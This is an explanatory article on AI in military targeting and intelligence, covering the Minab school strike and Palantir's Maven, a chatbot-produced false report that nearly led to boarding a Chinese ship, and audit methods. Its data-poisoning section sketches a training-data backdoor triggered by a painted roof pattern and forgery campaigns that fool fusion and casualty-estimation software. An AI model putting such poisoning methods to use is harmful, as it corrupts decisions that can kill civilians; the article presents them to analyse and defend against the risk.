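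Later reports of its progress are hard to reconcile. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that an intelligence review had been delayed. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, covers the same report and says a final phase had not begun. Yet officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the full investigation had been nearly complete for several months. These accounts may concern separate reviews. The Pentagon had still not released its findings or publicly accepted responsibility. UN investigators had found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence".

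### Did AI contribute?

The false label predated the war by years, and no account attributes it to AI. People have made similar mistakes without such software. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misidentified the building, and the databases meant to catch the error still listed the embassy at its former address.

AI could still have made the old error harder to catch. Officials involved in the Minab investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. The officials also said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The school came out of this process as a recommended target for the first day. "Recommended" could mean an algorithm ranked the site highly, or only that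 planners used the platform to sort a list they had already chosen.

Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with the officials' account, because the software could have done everything its contract required while its users believed it did more. In that case, each side would have assumed that the other was checking whether the entry was current.

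The evidence for AI's involvement comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry, and some of them may prefer to blame software rather than colleagues. Maven's logs could help settle whether AI contributed if they show who opened the satellite image, for how long, and whether the ranking moved the school up the list. For now, outdated data is a well-supported cause, and over-reliance on AI is a plausible but unproven contributor.

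Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, another safeguard, by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No such team reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had not involved the team in planning. At 30 minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take ten people 50 hours each, while one person working 40 hours a week would need about three months. A review might have saved the school, since these teams map the civilian surroundings of a target and the football pitch was visible from space, but nobody can be sure.

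After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the newspaper that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many. The functions resemble the protective software that Devitt describes and may well help. But a check limited to the same database would have found a consistent record of a military site. Identifying the school would have required the analyst's 2019 note, recent images or a public map.

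On 16 September, critics testified to Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under manual control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon's position, stated in June and reported by NDTV, is that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

That answer does not address the witnesses' objection that people may approve a strike without having had time to check it. Officials have described the failure at Minab as an accumulation of small decisions, most of them apparently made by people.

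### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

Two days after the hearing, CNN disclosed a case in which people did catch the error. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military in the spring, during the Iran war. According to that intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

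Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) is the fullest retelling of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

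The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because it put the chatbot's answer in a form that officers were used to trusting. An officer might have questioned the same answer pasted into an email. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the interception. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

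The reason for the closer look is not public. The stakes may have contributed, since boarding a Chinese ship is rare and dangerous, and senior officers would want to get it right. The school in Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets on a single day. If decisions that look unusual get more scrutiny, a false entry in a long target list is more likely to be missed than a false report about one ship.

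CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The two kinds may be similar. A former senior official described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, but the published facts do not establish whether the chatbot invented the nuclear link or misread a real item in the intelligence.

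Later versions of the story differ in other ways. A summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst rather than the chatbot. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* adds that the supposed components were going to Iran, which the fuller retellings do not mention. All these versions rely on CNN's anonymous sources, so they do not independently confirm the story. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

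The sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the government has no single standard for verifying the output of AI tools. Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, a Serbian account of the CNN report, reports their view that AI puts pressure on analysts to issue intelligence faster, and that younger analysts may be more willing to trust it without enough checking. One source familiar with military policy saw "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

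The Pentagon has not announced any change in response. A modest change would be to require every intelligence report to identify the passages a model wrote and link each claim to the original intelligence. With that rule, officials could have checked the nuclear claim before aircraft took off.

### Data poisoning

No account suggests that anyone planted false information about the ship or the school, but an adversary could, and a planted error would spread through a chain in the same way as an accidental one. Data poisoning, in the broad sense, means corrupting the data that an AI system learns from or analyses.

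An adversary who can alter the training data can cause a model to make specific errors. For example, if someone adds pictures of fuel depots with a certain pattern painted on the roof and labels them "farm", the finished model may identify ordinary depots correctly and pass its tests, yet miss any depot with that pattern. Models that developers later adapt from it may have the same fault.

Corrupting the data a finished system analyses is often easier, because some of it is public. Homeland Security News Wire explains that decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to mix their own intelligence with commercial and open sources. Each added source gives an adversary another place to insert false data, and AI makes forged documents and synthetic images cheap to produce.

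In the fuel depot example, an enemy who wanted to discredit the attacking force could make the dairy look like a depot. The enemy might forge delivery records, post fake pictures of fuel lorries and alter a commercial database so that the site appears to have no civilian workers. The fusion component would raise its confidence score because the sources agreed. The collateral damage program would use the altered database to predict few casualties, which would move the dairy up the ranking. A commander might take the confident identification and the low casualty estimate as separate reasons to approve the strike, although the same forgery campaign had produced both.

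Forgeries can fool both human analysts and AI models, but an enemy with a copy of a model can test forgeries against it privately until one works, which it cannot do with a particular analyst. Feldman and colleagues describe a further danger, in which an adversary floods a classifier with false alarms while making the real threats harder to detect. Operators who respond by lowering the classifier's sensitivity would make those threats easier to hide.

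Besides using diverse models, Feldman and colleagues recommend regularly modifying or rebuilding them, so that an enemy who obtains one cannot rely on it completely. Neither measure would help if all the models read the same forged delivery records. A force also needs at least one source that it collects separately and keeps out of the shared database, such as a fresh satellite picture. That takes time, so it makes most sense for targets near civilians and for decisions that could widen a war.

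### What the record leaves out

| Case | Where the error entered | What could have corrected it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Crew reports of code and altitude | Data that Aegis had recorded | Recommendations on displays and stress |
| Patriot (Tornado) | Software's classification of the aircraft | Working identification equipment or a wider air picture | Recommendation for more operator control |
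| Minab | Outdated database entry | Satellite images and an analyst's 2019 note | New checks in Maven, according to one unnamed source |
| Chinese ship | Chatbot's reading of intelligence | Closer examination, which came in time | None announced |

In all four cases, people acted, or prepared to act, on a false identification that other available information might have corrected. This supports giving the decision-maker a separate source of evidence and time to use it. The cases are weak evidence of how often AI causes such errors, because only the ship case clearly began with an AI system's mistake.

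Hindsight also makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Investigators who know that a building was a school will search the files for signs that it was, and will often find some. The same files may contain thousands of equally worrying notes about sites that really were military. Judging whether the 2019 note should have stopped the strike requires knowing how many similar notes were false alarms.

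The selection of cases is uneven too. The world learned about Minab because so many children died, while a strike on an empty warehouse wrongly listed as an arms store might never lead to an inquiry. Successes are also missing, because the news seldom covers a nomination that an analyst rejects after two minutes, even if software prompted the doubt. The Patriot inquiry could compare the system's failures with 41,000 sorties, but no similar public figure exists for Maven's nominations or for intelligence reports written with chatbots.

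Civil aviation partly solves this problem by letting crews report near misses confidentially, and armed forces could do the same for AI. They could also have analysts who had no access to the original target folders check a random sample of past strikes. If the analysts checked 300 of the roughly 13,000 targets struck in Iran and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, using the rule of thumb that the upper limit is three divided by the sample size. A 1% error rate would still mean as many as 130 wrong targets. To lower that limit to 13 wrong targets, they would have to check about 3,000 and find no mistakes.
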